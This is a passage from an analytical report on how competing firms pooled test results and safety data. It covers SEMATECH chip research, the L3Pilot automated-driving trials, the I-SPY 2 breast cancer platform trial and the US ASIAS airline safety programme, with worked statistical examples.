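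GAO's auditors relied mostly on interviews for their 1991 review. All seven executives in the review said that SEMATECH's research had improved their operations, and four said their companies had adopted its methods for evaluating and improving equipment. These executives were not neutral, because they helped oversee the programme.

Suppliers were more divided. In GAO's survey of 31 of them, 18 rated the benefits of taking part as good or excellent and 13 as fair or poor. The benefits went largely to suppliers that SEMATECH was paying to improve their own machines. Of the 13 with SEMATECH contracts, 11 gave a favourable rating, compared with only seven of the 18 without contracts.

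In 1992 GAO expected SEMATECH to meet its target of making advanced chips with only American equipment by the end of that year. The original aim had been world leadership, but GAO expected American companies only to match Japan in equipment. Japanese manufacturers would still have lower costs because more of their chips met specifications.

### Complaints from former members and small firms

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. SEMATECH's new direction had made cooperation easier, but Irwin and Klenow report that all three companies objected to it. They had joined to develop processes for making more advanced chips, and complained that SEMATECH was now giving cash to equipment companies instead.

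GAO took almost the opposite view. It criticised SEMATECH for not studying the suppliers' decline at the start. An early study could have led SEMATECH to direct money to suppliers sooner and perhaps build a cheaper plant for testing individual machines. Both criticisms could be right, because equipment projects could help the industry as a whole without being worth the fee to every member.

Small companies complained about the fees. A company with $50 million in chip sales would pay the $1 million minimum, or 2 per cent of its sales, while one with $3 billion would pay the $15 million maximum, or half a per cent. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. GAO interviewed executives at ten non-member companies, which had generally benefited only slightly, if at all. Even so, executives at five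 of them thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's competitive position at least moderately.

Outsiders also objected to rules that gave members first use of the results. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers disliked this rule too, because they lost customers because of it. SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991 but still let members acquire new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

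The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, argued that members should get some advantage, because companies would have little reason to pay if outsiders got the same benefits for free. GAO suggested a compromise in which smaller companies could join as associates and take part in some of the programme. Four of the non-member executives said information about the research, or access to seminars, workshops and technical papers, would help them most.

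## Car makers: automated driving on public roads in L3Pilot

In L3Pilot, rival car makers tested their own unreleased products, whereas SEMATECH's members had mostly tested machines made by other companies. A bad result could have embarrassed a participant, so the partners pooled their results in a way meant to stop anyone from working out whose car had produced each result.

The road tests ran from April 2019 to February 2021. Most of the driving functions were at level 3 on the scale of the engineering association SAE International, at which the car does the driving but a person must take over when prompted. The parking functions were at level 4, at which nobody has to take over as long as the car is within its permitted conditions.

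The project had 34 partners, including car makers, suppliers and research institutes. Its budget was €68 million, of which the EU paid €36 million, according to L3Pilot's closing brochure. According to the project summary in VTT's *Piloting Automated Driving on European Roads*, European industry could meet competition from the US and Asia only by working together. SEMATECH's founders had reasoned in much the same way about competition from Japan.

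L3Pilot originally planned for 100 vehicles and 1,000 test drivers in 11 countries. But Connected Automated Driving's *L3Pilot* (2021) reports that about 750 people took part, in 70 cars and seven countries: Belgium, Germany, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden and the United Kingdom. (The figure of ten countries in Bellotti and colleagues dates from when the tests were still running. They also counted 13 vehicle owners, while the final count was 14.) The cars covered more than 400,000 kilometres. Chalmers, a Swedish technical university, reports that the cars drove themselves for half of that distance and people drove the other half for comparison.

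This is a very short distance for measuring safety. The automated half was about 125,000 miles, less than a two-thousandth of the 275 million needed to show that automated cars match human drivers' record on deaths. L3Pilot could study how the cars drove and how people reacted to them, but it had to estimate the effect on deaths and injuries by simulation.

### One trip through the data chain

Suppose a prototype makes a 40-minute trip on a motorway while cameras film the road and the driver. An automated car can produce thousands of different signals, and each maker logs them in its own format.

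The maker then converts the log into the Common Data Format, the project's own file format, with one file for each trip. Connected Automated Driving's *L3Pilot Common Data Format* explains that the partners drastically cut the list of signals to those the later analysis needed. The file describes the car's movements and position, the lane markings and the objects around the car. Makers could keep logging as before if they wrote software to convert the logs. The partners also published the format, which revealed nothing about any maker's car.

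Next, the maker sends the file to its chosen research partner, which runs the same scripts as every other site. The scripts first calculate quantities that the car did not log directly, such as time headway, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, a gap of 45 metres is a headway of 1.5 seconds. The scripts then split the drive into scenarios, such as following another vehicle, changing lane or approaching a traffic jam. They record a "cut-in" when a new vehicle ahead is close enough, slow enough and has come from a neighbouring lane. An analyst can check the video and discard wrongly detected scenarios.

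Another program divides the trip by driving mode (automated or manual), type of road and scenario, then calculates performance indicators such as mean speed or the number of harsh brakings per hour. It also saves short numerical descriptions of single events, which the project called datapoints. One datapoint might give the car's speed when it began to brake for a traffic jam. Only the indicators and datapoints go to the project's shared Consolidated Database.

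The database also restricted access by role, according to Bellotti and colleagues. Vehicle owners could retrieve only their own entries. Analysts could see entries from every owner, but only the kind they needed: traffic researchers saw the driving indicators, researchers estimating wider effects saw the datapoints, and those studying users saw the questionnaires. The administrator could see all entries if necessary but could not tell whose they were.

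Owners could check and edit the indicators before uploading them, and could delete entries afterwards. This let them correct errors from a faulty sensor, but an owner could also have removed an embarrassing result, and probably only its research partner would have noticed. Makers had little reason to cheat because nobody was going to rank them. A test with more at stake would need a record of every change.

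### From a research question to a number

The researchers started with broad questions and narrowed each one until they could answer it with data from a car's sensors. One began as "What is the impact of the ADF on driving behaviour?", where ADF stands for automated driving function. They narrowed this to the ADF's effect on speed, and then to its effect on speed in one scenario, such as following another vehicle.

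They then hypothesized that mean speed is the same whether the function or a person is driving, a claim the data could contradict. The performance indicator for this test is mean speed, which can be calculated from the car's forward speed alone, and every car already records that signal. A second hypothesis, that speed varies by the same amount in both cases, uses the standard deviation of the same signal.

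An invented example shows how an analyst could use these indicators. Suppose the database holds 200 stretches of automated motorway driving behind another vehicle, with an average speed of 104 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 between stretches. It also holds 200 manual stretches, with an average of 107 km/h and a standard deviation of 12. The difference is 3 km/h, and its standard error is

√(10²/200 + 12²/200) ≈ 1.1 km/h

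The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would be unlikely if automation had no effect and the stretches were independent. But several stretches may come from the same trip, with the same traffic and weather, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The comparison could also mislead if people switched the function off when traffic became difficult. Sorting the data by road type and scenario only partly solves this problem.

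Bellotti and colleagues found that some of the common definitions failed on real data. Safety drivers (people in the test cars who could take control) often made lane changes themselves or had to approve them. The software started a new scenario each time control passed between the car and the driver, so a single lane change could appear in the database as three short ones. The team changed the software to record each lane change as one scenario and note any change of control during it. Companies planning a joint test could expect similar problems, which is a good reason to run a small trial first.

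### The rule against ranking makers

L3Pilot had a strict rule that nobody should be able to identify, rank or compare manufacturers or their systems from anything shared inside or outside the project. Bellotti and colleagues explain that such comparisons would have harmed the manufacturers' competitiveness at a crucial stage of development.

The database's coded identifiers helped to enforce the rule. The owner of a trip combined a secret word with details such as the driver's name and the place, and put them through a hash function. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string of characters, but is practically impossible to run backwards. Part of the string became the trip's identifier. Without the secret word, a competitor might have guessed likely names and places, hashed them and looked for a match. The database could also hide the identifiers from other users altogether.

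L3Pilot's *Evaluation plan* (2020) covers 20 driving functions at 16 test sites and groups the functions so that the results would describe automated driving in general rather than any one brand's version. Grouping also made it harder to trace a result to a contributor. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent tracing if the project had published results for each function, and the danger is greater when there are few contributors.

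The rule hid differences between the makers' systems. Suppose three makers' cars each drive the same distance and brake harshly 2, 2 and 11 times per 1,000 kilometres. The pooled rate is 5, which matches none of their individual rates. From that figure, a car buyer can't tell which system to avoid, and a regulator can't tell whether the whole technology has a problem or only one company does. The third maker can compare its own rate with the average and see that it is doing badly, but it can't find out which competitor has solved the problem, or how.

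The researchers lost information too. If the automated cars in the earlier example were slower because one maker had set a low top speed, an analyst who could not group the entries by maker might mistake that company's choice for a general effect of automation. The rule also kept the project's results from putting public pressure on any maker whose system performed poorly. L3Pilot could study how automated driving might affect European traffic without naming the makers, but a test meant to show which products are safe enough to use would have to name them, at least to a regulator.

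### What the tests found

Silla, Malin and colleagues (2021) estimated how many of today's road accidents automated driving would prevent each year in the EU and three other countries, depending on the share of cars that had it.

| Function | Share of cars | Fatal accidents prevented | Accidents with serious injuries prevented | Accidents with slight injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5% | 37 | 253 | 1,604 |
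| Motorway | 10% | 78 | 555 | 3,492 |
| Motorway | 30% | 246 | 1,665 | 10,467 |
| Urban | 5% | 188 | 2,805 | 14,730 |
| Urban | 10% | 377 | 5,611 | 29,459 |
| Urban | 30% | 1,130 | 16,833 | 88,377 |

Fahrenkrog, Olleja and colleagues (2021) describe the simulations behind these estimates. For motorways, the researchers reconstructed real crashes and near-crashes, then simulated each one again with an automated car. This method bases every simulation on a real event but leaves out the surrounding traffic. For towns, they randomly generated many artificial situations from statistics about real driving and simulated each with and without automation. In both cases, they subtracted the harm that automation added from the harm it prevented.

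The urban estimates deserve less confidence than the motorway ones. With 30 per cent of cars equipped, automation is estimated to prevent more than four times as many fatal accidents in towns as on motorways. Yet Autovista24's *L3Pilot showcases autonomous driving and automotive collaboration* reports just over 22,000 automated kilometres in urban traffic, compared with about 200,000 on motorways. The urban estimates also rise almost exactly in proportion to the share of equipped cars, which suggests that the calculation mostly multiplied a fixed benefit per car by the number of equipped cars.

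Changes in how much people drive could offset some of the benefit. Weber and Page (2021) found in *ADF Impact Assessment* that automation makes travelling by car more pleasant. It might also lead a significant share of drivers to drive more, drive in the rush hour, or switch from public transport to the car.

The partners also surveyed about 36,000 people worldwide. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final report on the EU's research portal, 42 per cent said they intended to use a level 3 car. The people who tried the prototypes were clearly positive, but may not have been typical drivers. ERTICO's *Stellantis CRF presents its contributions to the L3Pilot automated driving project* describes all 750 as professional drivers with experience of level 3 functions, whereas CORDIS calls them simply test persons. If ERTICO is right, their opinions are a poor guide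 to how ordinary buyers would react.

The test conditions were also not typical. The cars were prototypes that drove themselves only in places and conditions their systems could handle, and national rules required a safety driver in some situations. Public authorities also wanted evidence that a system was safe before they allowed it on the open road, so the tests presumably left out the least reliable systems. Parking was the most mature function, according to Andreone (2021), but the cars still had trouble mapping their surroundings at close range when parking.

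The project's final report on CORDIS calls the results "somewhat inconclusive" and concludes that the systems were not yet mature enough. It adds that automated driving will bring only small benefits if it works only in good weather and simple traffic. The rule against ranking may have made it easier for the project to be this frank about its own results, because no company had to take the blame.

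### The successor project, Hi-Drive

L3Pilot's successor, Hi-Drive, focused on this weakness and tried to widen the range of conditions in which automated cars could work. Volkswagen led the 53-month project, according to the trade publication EVMagz.

Like L3Pilot, Hi-Drive fed real driving data into simulations to estimate how automation would affect traffic as a whole. EVMagz reports that if 30 per cent of vehicles were automated, fatal accidents on motorways could fall by about 20 per cent and deaths in towns by about 22 per cent.

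New cars in Europe must already have certain driver-assistance systems, which will prevent some accidents even if nobody buys an automated car. To make their estimates more realistic, the researchers therefore also compared automated cars with a future in which every car has these systems. This lowered the estimated reduction in accidents from 18–19 per cent to 16–17 per cent on motorways, and from about 22 to about 18 per cent in towns. Developers of other technologies could also overestimate a new product's benefits if they compared it with today's conditions instead of those expected when people will use it.

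### Why companies still withhold crash data

Average speeds and headways are among the easier things for rivals to share. A record of a crash or near-crash would often be more useful to a competitor's engineers, but averaging removes the details that make it useful.

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked with such data, each at a different organisation developing automated driving. The interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The sample was small and Western, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. They suspect that these people were more willing than most to discuss confidential work, so the industry as a whole may be even more secretive.

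All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One complained that so many automated cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data repeatedly. They didn't regard privacy law or storage costs as the main obstacles. Most of their companies already blurred faces and had ways to reduce data volume. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes serve as an excuse.

The participants were more worried about what a competitor could learn from the data. They described four kinds of information that a crash dataset could reveal.

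The first is how a company defines a safety-critical event. The industry has no standard definition, so each company writes its own rules for finding such events in its recordings. One participant's team searched for images of a person lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist would probably end up there after a serious collision. A competitor that received the dataset could work out the rule from the examples.

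Data can also reveal the design of a company's sensors and software, including those in unreleased prototypes. A third worry is that a collection of failures shows where the system is weak. One engineer described going through every image that a model had got wrong, finding the reason, adding similar images to the training data and testing the model again. The resulting dataset is a fairly complete history of the company's mistakes and how it corrected them. Finally, the recordings may show who was at fault. Many of the rare events involved drivers who were breaking the law or looking at their phones, and drivers might refuse to be recorded if the company shared such evidence.

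Companies also spend a lot of money preparing the data. One participant's employer had between 600 and 700 people in the United States labelling recordings. Another participant called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market. L3Pilot's partners could share mean speeds without giving away that kind of investment, since calculating them took little work once the common software existed.

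Mandatory crash reporting has not filled the gap. Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies share little beyond what the rules require. The forms companies file in the United States are mostly text, and even the most comprehensive public datasets lack basic details such as the exact time of a crash or the car's speed at that moment. None of the study's participants reported using outside crash data to design their vehicles.

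Some participants thought companies could cooperate without handing over their data. One company was working on federated learning, in which a shared model trains on each company's data in turn while the data stay where they are, so each company benefits from the others' data. One participant said that similar methods in healthcare had improved the performance of algorithms by 30 to 40 per cent, though the study does not check this claim. It is unclear how companies would divide the benefit if one of them contributed most of the useful crash data.

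Sandhaus and colleagues also propose a shared simulator, to which companies would contribute dangerous road situations while withholding the software their cars use to handle them. L3Pilot's datapoints already described single events in enough detail for researchers to simulate them. A shared simulator could also test every company's system on the same dangerous situation, but the companies would then have to decide whether to publish the scores.

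The researchers suggest that universities could act as intermediaries for the data, much as L3Pilot's research partners did. Several interviewees said they would be more open to sharing with academics than with other companies. The researchers want universities to sign only agreements that commit the company to publishing an adequate dataset. That condition would help other scientists, but it could deter the companies with the most to hide. The researchers also recommend that lawmakers distinguish between safety knowledge that companies must share and design knowledge that they may keep. The interviews suggest that this distinction will be hard to make, because a company's rule for recognising an injured cyclist is both safety knowledge and design knowledge.

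## Drug companies: one shared clinical trial in I-SPY 2

In I-SPY 2, an American breast cancer trial that began in 2010, researchers tested rival companies' drugs. All the participating hospitals followed one protocol (the document that sets out how to run a trial), and the researchers compared every drug with one shared control group of patients who received only standard treatment. They published the results under each drug's name, whereas L3Pilot's partners hid which car maker had produced each result.

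Drug companies usually run a separate trial for each new drug. I-SPY 2 was a platform trial, meaning that drugs could enter and leave while it continued. The statistician Donald Berry designed it and coined the term "platform trial". Berry reports in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) that 18 companies provided funding and contributed 23 treatments, nine of which succeeded. He says the trial ended in 2022 and a trial with a very different design replaced it. The official registry entry, *I-SPY TRIAL* (2010), still listed it as recruiting in April 2024, perhaps because the successor kept the same entry.

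The patients had fairly large tumours and a high risk that the cancer would return. They took the drugs before surgery, so doctors could see within about six months whether the treatment had worked. The researchers counted the treatment as a success if no cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery, a result called a pathological complete response.

### Who ran the trial

The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that supports the US government's medical research agency, sponsored the trial until 2012, when another non-profit, Quantum Leap Healthcare Collaborative, took over. According to slides published by the National Academies, the foundation negotiated and held the contracts with the hospitals, drug companies and makers of diagnostic tests. Each company therefore contracted with a neutral intermediary and did not have to negotiate with its rivals.

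The foundation also held a single application with the US regulator, the FDA, to test unapproved drugs in people. This let the organisers add a drug without writing a new protocol. UCSF's *New Biomarker Classifications May Improve Treatment for High-Risk Breast Cancer Patients* (2022) lists the FDA as a member of the consortium, together with academic medical centres, patient advocates and companies. Success in I-SPY 2 made a drug ready for a larger trial but did not give it FDA approval.

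Companies could propose drugs but did not choose among them. Laura Esserman, the surgeon who led the trial, described the process in slides from around the time the trial launched. A focus group of companies drew up a broad list, the trial's investigators narrowed it, and an independent panel approved the final choices. The selection did not depend on which companies gave money. Once a drug was in the trial, its maker had little influence over how it was tested. For example, *Safety and efficacy of HSP90 inhibitor ganetespib for neoadjuvant treatment* reports that ganetespib's manufacturer supplied the drug and funding but had no part in designing the study, analysing the data or writing the paper.

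Ownership of inventions was harder to settle. Esserman warned that whoever holds the intellectual property "makes or breaks the collaboration". The foundation managed the data and inventions that came out of the trial, and treated the inventions as precompetitive so that no company would be the only one to benefit. One such invention might be a new way to recognise tumours that respond to a class of drugs. The drugs already belonged to their makers. Hospitals needed finished doses and safety information, but a company could keep its manufacturing methods secret.

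The organisers also limited who saw results early. Each month, statisticians recalculated each drug's results and an independent safety board met. Under Esserman's plan, a company would receive its drug's results when the drug succeeded. If the trial stopped assigning new patients to a drug, the researchers kept this confidential until everyone already on it had undergone surgery. Otherwise the news could have affected those patients' care, and probably the company's share price.

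### How patients were matched to drugs

Breast tumours differ so much that a drug can work well in one group of patients and fail in another, so the researchers classified each tumour with three tests. One test checked for hormone receptors, and another for HER2, a protein that makes some tumours grow faster. The third, a 70-gene test called MammaPrint, sorted tumours into two risk groups. Each test had two possible results, which gave eight subtypes.

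A computer then randomly assigned each patient to a treatment. Rugo, Olopade and colleagues (2016) report in *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer* that 20 per cent of patients went to the control group. The rest were more likely to receive drugs that had done well so far in their own subtype.

Suppose three drugs are open to a patient, and the results so far put their chances of being better than control in her subtype at 90, 60 and 30 per cent. She has a 20 per cent chance of joining the control group. The computer divides the other 80 per cent in proportion to the drugs' three probabilities, so she has a 40 per cent chance of getting the first drug, about 27 per cent for the second and about 13 per cent for the third. If the second drug then starts to do better, the next patient with her subtype will have a higher chance of getting it.

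Six months is a long time to wait before updating these chances, so the researchers used MRI scans taken 3 and 12 weeks into treatment to estimate how likely each patient was to have a complete response.

Berry argues that this method, called adaptive randomisation, helped the patients in the trial as well as future ones. Of the 115 patients who received the drug neratinib, 37 per cent had a complete response, compared with 20 per cent of control patients. He attributes 7 percentage points of the difference to the drug and 10 to adaptive randomisation, which gave neratinib mainly to patients likely to benefit. The 10-point figure probably overstates the gain from adaptive randomisation, because some subtypes also respond better to ordinary chemotherapy. In the group where neratinib did best, 33 per cent of control patients had a complete response, so patients on neratinib would have done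 better than the average control patient even if the drug had no effect.

### When a drug succeeded or failed

The researchers judged each drug in up to ten groups of patients, which they called signatures. Some were broad, such as everyone with a HER2-negative tumour, and others covered only one or two subtypes.

A drug "graduated" if, in at least one of the ten signatures, it had a predicted chance of at least 85 per cent of succeeding in a hypothetical later trial. That trial would have 300 patients, half of them on the drug, with the same control treatment and measure of success as I-SPY 2. The researchers dropped a drug if its predicted chance was below 10 per cent in all ten signatures. I-SPY 2 could assign no more than 120 patients to any one drug.

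The researchers calculated the prediction by averaging the chance of success over all the possible response rates, giving more weight to the more likely ones. They did this because too few patients had been tested to show exactly how well the drug worked. Suppose it appears to produce complete responses in 51 per cent of patients, compared with 26 per cent for control. If those rates were exactly right, a 300-patient trial would almost certainly succeed. But the true rates might be 40 and 33 per cent, and then only about one such trial in four would produce a statistically significant result.

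### Veliparib and carboplatin

The first treatment to graduate was a combination of AbbVie's experimental drug veliparib and an existing chemotherapy drug, carboplatin. Veliparib blocks an enzyme that cells use to repair their DNA, so researchers hoped it would make carboplatin's damage more deadly to cancer cells. Between 2010 and 2012, 72 patients received the combination and 44 joined the control group. Both groups received standard chemotherapy.

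The benefit appeared only in triple-negative cancer, which lacks both HER2 and hormone receptors. Rugo and colleagues give these estimates, with 95 per cent probability intervals in brackets:

| Type of cancer | Complete response with the combination | Complete response with control | Predicted chance of success in a later trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative | 51% (36–66%) | 26% (9–43%) | 88% |
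| Hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative | 14% (3–25%) | 19% (5–33%) | 8% |

The intervals are wide because only 39 patients on the combination and 21 control patients had triple-negative cancer. The estimates also come from a statistical model that uses results from related subtypes, and the researchers did not publish the raw counts for each subtype. The groups also differed in how many patients had a harmful mutation in a BRCA gene: 12 of the 72 on the combination, compared with two of the 44 control patients. Drugs like veliparib can kill cells with faulty BRCA genes, so this imbalance may have made the combination look better. The combination also had serious side effects. During the first stage of treatment, 71 per cent of patients on it developed a severe shortage of a type of white blood cell, compared with 2 per cent of control patients.

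Rugo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the two drugs. Carboplatin might have accounted for much of the benefit, since adding it without veliparib in an earlier trial with 443 patients had raised the complete response rate in triple-negative cancer from 41 to 54 per cent.

AbbVie paid for a larger trial, BrighTNess, to settle the question. Doctors at 145 sites in 15 countries randomly assigned 634 patients with triple-negative cancer to one of three treatments. According to *Addition of the PARP inhibitor veliparib plus carboplatin or carboplatin alone* (2018), 53 per cent of those who received veliparib and carboplatin had a complete response, compared with 58 per cent of those who received carboplatin without veliparib and 31 per cent of those who received neither. The combination therefore beat standard chemotherapy, as expected from I-SPY 2, but adding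 veliparib to carboplatin did not improve the response rate.

Geyer, Sikov and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term efficacy and safety of addition of carboplatin with or without veliparib*, found the same pattern after a median of 4.5 years. Four years after surgery, 78 per cent of patients who had received both drugs were alive without a recurrence or new cancer, compared with 79 per cent of those who had received carboplatin without veliparib and 69 per cent of those who had received neither. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* points out that both trials used a low, continuous dose of veliparib, and suggests that giving it intermittently might work better.

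I-SPY 2 correctly predicted that the treatment would succeed but did not show which drug in it was responsible. A third group, given only carboplatin, would have helped to answer this, but it would have used patients who could have tested another company's drug. Organisers of an early pooled test face this trade-off whenever a new product is combined with an older one. They can reasonably screen the combination first, provided that a later test separates the two products' effects before anyone credits the new one.

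The choice of outcome also mattered. MDedge's *pCR 'not a clinically meaningful endpoint'* objects in its title that a complete response does not matter in itself. Patients care more about surviving and staying free of cancer. Rugo and colleagues could reply that patients with triple-negative cancer who have a complete response do much better afterwards. The BrighTNess results partly support that reply, though the complete response rate made carboplatin's benefit look larger than the later results did. Carboplatin raised the complete response rate by 27 points, but the share of patients free of recurrence or new cancer after four years rose by only about 11 points, and overall survival did not differ significantly.

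The outcome was simpler for another graduate, pembrolizumab. *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* reports that a larger trial confirmed I-SPY 2's prediction for the drug in triple-negative breast cancer. Berry counts four graduates that have since won marketing approval for early breast cancer.

### How many patients a shared control group saves

Suppose five companies each want to compare a new drug with standard treatment, using 60 patients on the drug and 60 controls. Five separate trials would need 600 patients, 300 of them controls. If the companies shared one group of 60 controls, they would need only 360 patients. For *k* drugs with *n* patients in each group, sharing saves (*k* − 1) × *n* patients.

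However, a chance error in the shared control group affects every comparison. If the 60 controls do unusually badly, all five drugs will look better than they are. The organisers might therefore recruit 120 controls. They would still need 180 fewer patients than five separate trials with 60 controls each, and the standard error of each comparison would be about 13 per cent smaller than with 60 shared controls. Companies testing AI models at the same workplaces could similarly share one group of staff working without AI.

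Sharing also makes a trial more attractive to patients. About four in five patients in I-SPY 2 received an experimental treatment, compared with half in a conventional trial with two equal groups.

### Controls from earlier years

Because I-SPY 2 ran for more than a decade, Berry also used control patients who had joined before a drug entered the trial. He calls this method a "time machine". He says it typically gave the researchers about ten times as many controls as patients on a drug.

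Comparing a drug with older controls can exaggerate its benefit if standard care has improved. Suppose 25 per cent of control patients had a complete response in 2011 and 33 per cent in 2018. A drug tested in 2018 with a response rate of 38 per cent would look 13 points better than the 2011 controls, but only 5 points better than the 2018 controls.

Berry's answer was to adjust the older results for changes over time and give them less weight. The trial kept recruiting control patients, so its statisticians could see how control results changed from year to year. This is reasonable if the model describes those changes accurately within each subtype, but a comparison with patients treated at the same time does not need such a model. Berry also has a stake in the method, since his consulting firm designs trials of this kind. Other pooled tests could publish both comparisons, so readers can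 see how much the result depends on older data.

The veliparib result did not have the problem. The drug was one of the first in the trial, and Rugo and colleagues compared patients who received it only with patients who joined the control group over the same period.

### Why companies agreed to be compared

Esserman expected companies to be wary. She said that each had strong views about what it had to protect, and that a precompetitive agreement was ideal but hard to achieve. Her solution was to make each company feel that it had its own "trial within a trial". The researchers compared each drug with the control group and did not publish a ranking.

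This only partly protected the companies. Anyone could compare the published results, although the drugs entered at different times and went to different mixes of patients. Adaptive randomisation also made the drugs compete for patients within each subtype. A company could not count on hiding a failure either. *Systemic therapies for inflammatory eye disease*, a review that discusses I-SPY 2's design, says the organisers had committed to publishing all the key results.

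In return, companies got a faster and cheaper test. Esserman's slides projected that the new approach could bring five drugs to market for $200 million with 1,000 to 3,000 volunteers, compared with $1 billion for a single drug developed the usual way. The projection looks optimistic, given that BrighTNess alone needed 634 patients to follow up one result. But even a poor result could save a company the cost of a large trial that was likely to fail.

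Drug companies can also safely reveal more than car makers or AI developers. A patent, unlike a trade secret, can stop competitors from copying a drug even after they know its chemical structure and how well it works.

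## Airlines: pooled flight data in the US ASIAS programme

Since October 2007, competing US airlines have pooled flight-recorder data and staff safety reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines and runs US air traffic control, launched it with the industry. Unlike I-SPY 2, ASIAS hides which company a result came from, but each airline can privately see how it compares with the rest.

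ASIAS analysts look for problems in data from airlines' normal flights, rather than from planned tests. This gives them far more data than a trial could, including recorder data from more than 32 million flights. But routes differ, so an airline that often lands near mountains will get more terrain warnings than one that flies over plains, even if its crews are equally careful.

### What the airlines share

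The airlines contribute two main kinds of confidential data: the digital record of each flight, downloaded from the aircraft, and reports in which pilots and other employees describe safety problems, including their own mistakes. Analysts may learn from a report why an aircraft did what its flight record shows. They combine both kinds of data with radar, weather and airport data.

The pool had large gaps in its early years. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that only 24 of the 44 member airlines supplied recorder data, which covered about 41 per cent of US airline flights. One airline captured only 60 to 75 per cent of its data each month because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest. ASIAS had no recorder data for some aircraft types that made between 100,000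 and 360,000 flights a year. Airlines also sorted staff reports into different categories, so analysts had to convert those categories into a common set.

### Who controls the data

A joint executive board oversees all use of the data. Its members come from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations. The board approves every analysis and passes the findings to a government-industry safety team. For airline flights, this is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decides whether airlines or the government should act.

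The neutral intermediary is MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on how the data may be collected, stored, used and shared. Airlines remove the names of the crew and company before submitting data. MITRE calculates the combined results and may use the data only as the board directs. According to NBAA, a trade body for business aviation, the FAA funds the programme. MITRE also runs a research centre for the FAA, so it is more clearly independent of the airlines than of their regulator.

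Employees, like companies, need protection, since a pilot who expects punishment for reporting a mistake will probably keep quiet. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how this protection works. A committee with members from management, the union and the FAA reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it as grounds for discipline, and federal regulations protect it from public disclosure. The committee cannot accept a report if the employee broke a rule deliberately or was grossly negligent, or if the event appears to involve a crime, drugs or alcohol, or deliberate falsification.

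These protections also keep the data from people who could use them to improve safety. FAA inspectors, who each oversee particular airlines, could not use the confidential data. The 2013 audit surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 216 of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS thought access to national trends would improve their oversight. They wanted to know what was going wrong at other airlines so they could look for the same problems at the ones they oversaw. The FAA had told the auditors that it would give staff who write guidance for inspectors access to trends in 2010, but by 2013 it had postponed this to December 2015. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still could not see national trends.

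Even accident investigators have limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request ASIAS information only about specific US airline accidents. The executive board must approve each request and the publication of anything the NTSB receives. Airlines therefore have a say in what the public learns from their data after a crash.

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, recommend a similar intermediary for autonomous vehicle data, partly because it could share the data without violating antitrust law. They describe MITRE as sharing data "with any requestees", which makes ASIAS sound much more open than it is. They also want companies to be required to share data, whereas airlines join ASIAS voluntarily and might not have joined if the public could see everything they contributed.

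### From a question to a safety measure

One early study began with reports of an increase in false, unnecessary or overly cautious terrain warnings on aircraft in Northern California. Such warnings are dangerous because crews may learn to ignore terrain warnings. A single airline could count its own warnings but could not easily tell whether its equipment, its crews or the local airspace was causing them.

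The executive board assigns a team to such a study, and analysts search the pooled data for the same event at every airline. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the early system could query de-identified data spread across private servers and matching data on government servers. Analysts add up the results and divide by the number of flights. In this case, the findings helped the FAA find other places nationwide with frequent terrain warnings. The FAA and airlines can respond to such findings by changing crew training, maintenance, or flight and air traffic control procedures.

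Data on another kind of warning show how an airline could use the average. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system detects another aircraft nearby, it first issues a traffic advisory to alert the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory telling them to climb or descend. Between February 2020 and February 2025, there were 21.7 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights nationwide.

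Suppose an airline has 90 resolution advisories on 30,000 flights, or 30 per 10,000. At the national rate it would expect about 65. If the advisories occur independently, the standard deviation is about √65, or 8. The airline's count is therefore about three standard deviations above the expected number, which is good reason to investigate. A small airline with the same rate would have nine advisories on 3,000 flights, compared with an expected six or seven. That difference could easily be chance, so a small airline gains more from the pool's findings than from comparing its own rate with the national one.

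The comparison can also arrive late. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, reviewed ASIAS data every month but told the NTSB that its own data took three to six months to appear.

Analysts can compare airports in the same way. At Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, the rate over the same five years was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, well below the national average. The airport ranked 114th out of 257, so by this indicator alone it did not look unusually dangerous.

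### Growth and the accident record

ASIAS had 11 airlines when MITRE began managing it in 2007, and 44 by January 2013. That number has hardly changed since. There were 41 in September 2020, which the FAA said accounted for 99 per cent of airline operations, and 45 in 2024. Most of the programme's later growth came from smaller operators. It had more than 250 participants in 2024, including over 150 organisations from general aviation, which covers private and business flying.

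In *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum credits ASIAS with helping to "dramatically improve aviation safety in the United States". McCollum was writing for MITRE, which has an interest in the programme's reputation. The claim is also hard to test because almost every airline joined, so there is no comparable group of airlines outside the programme.

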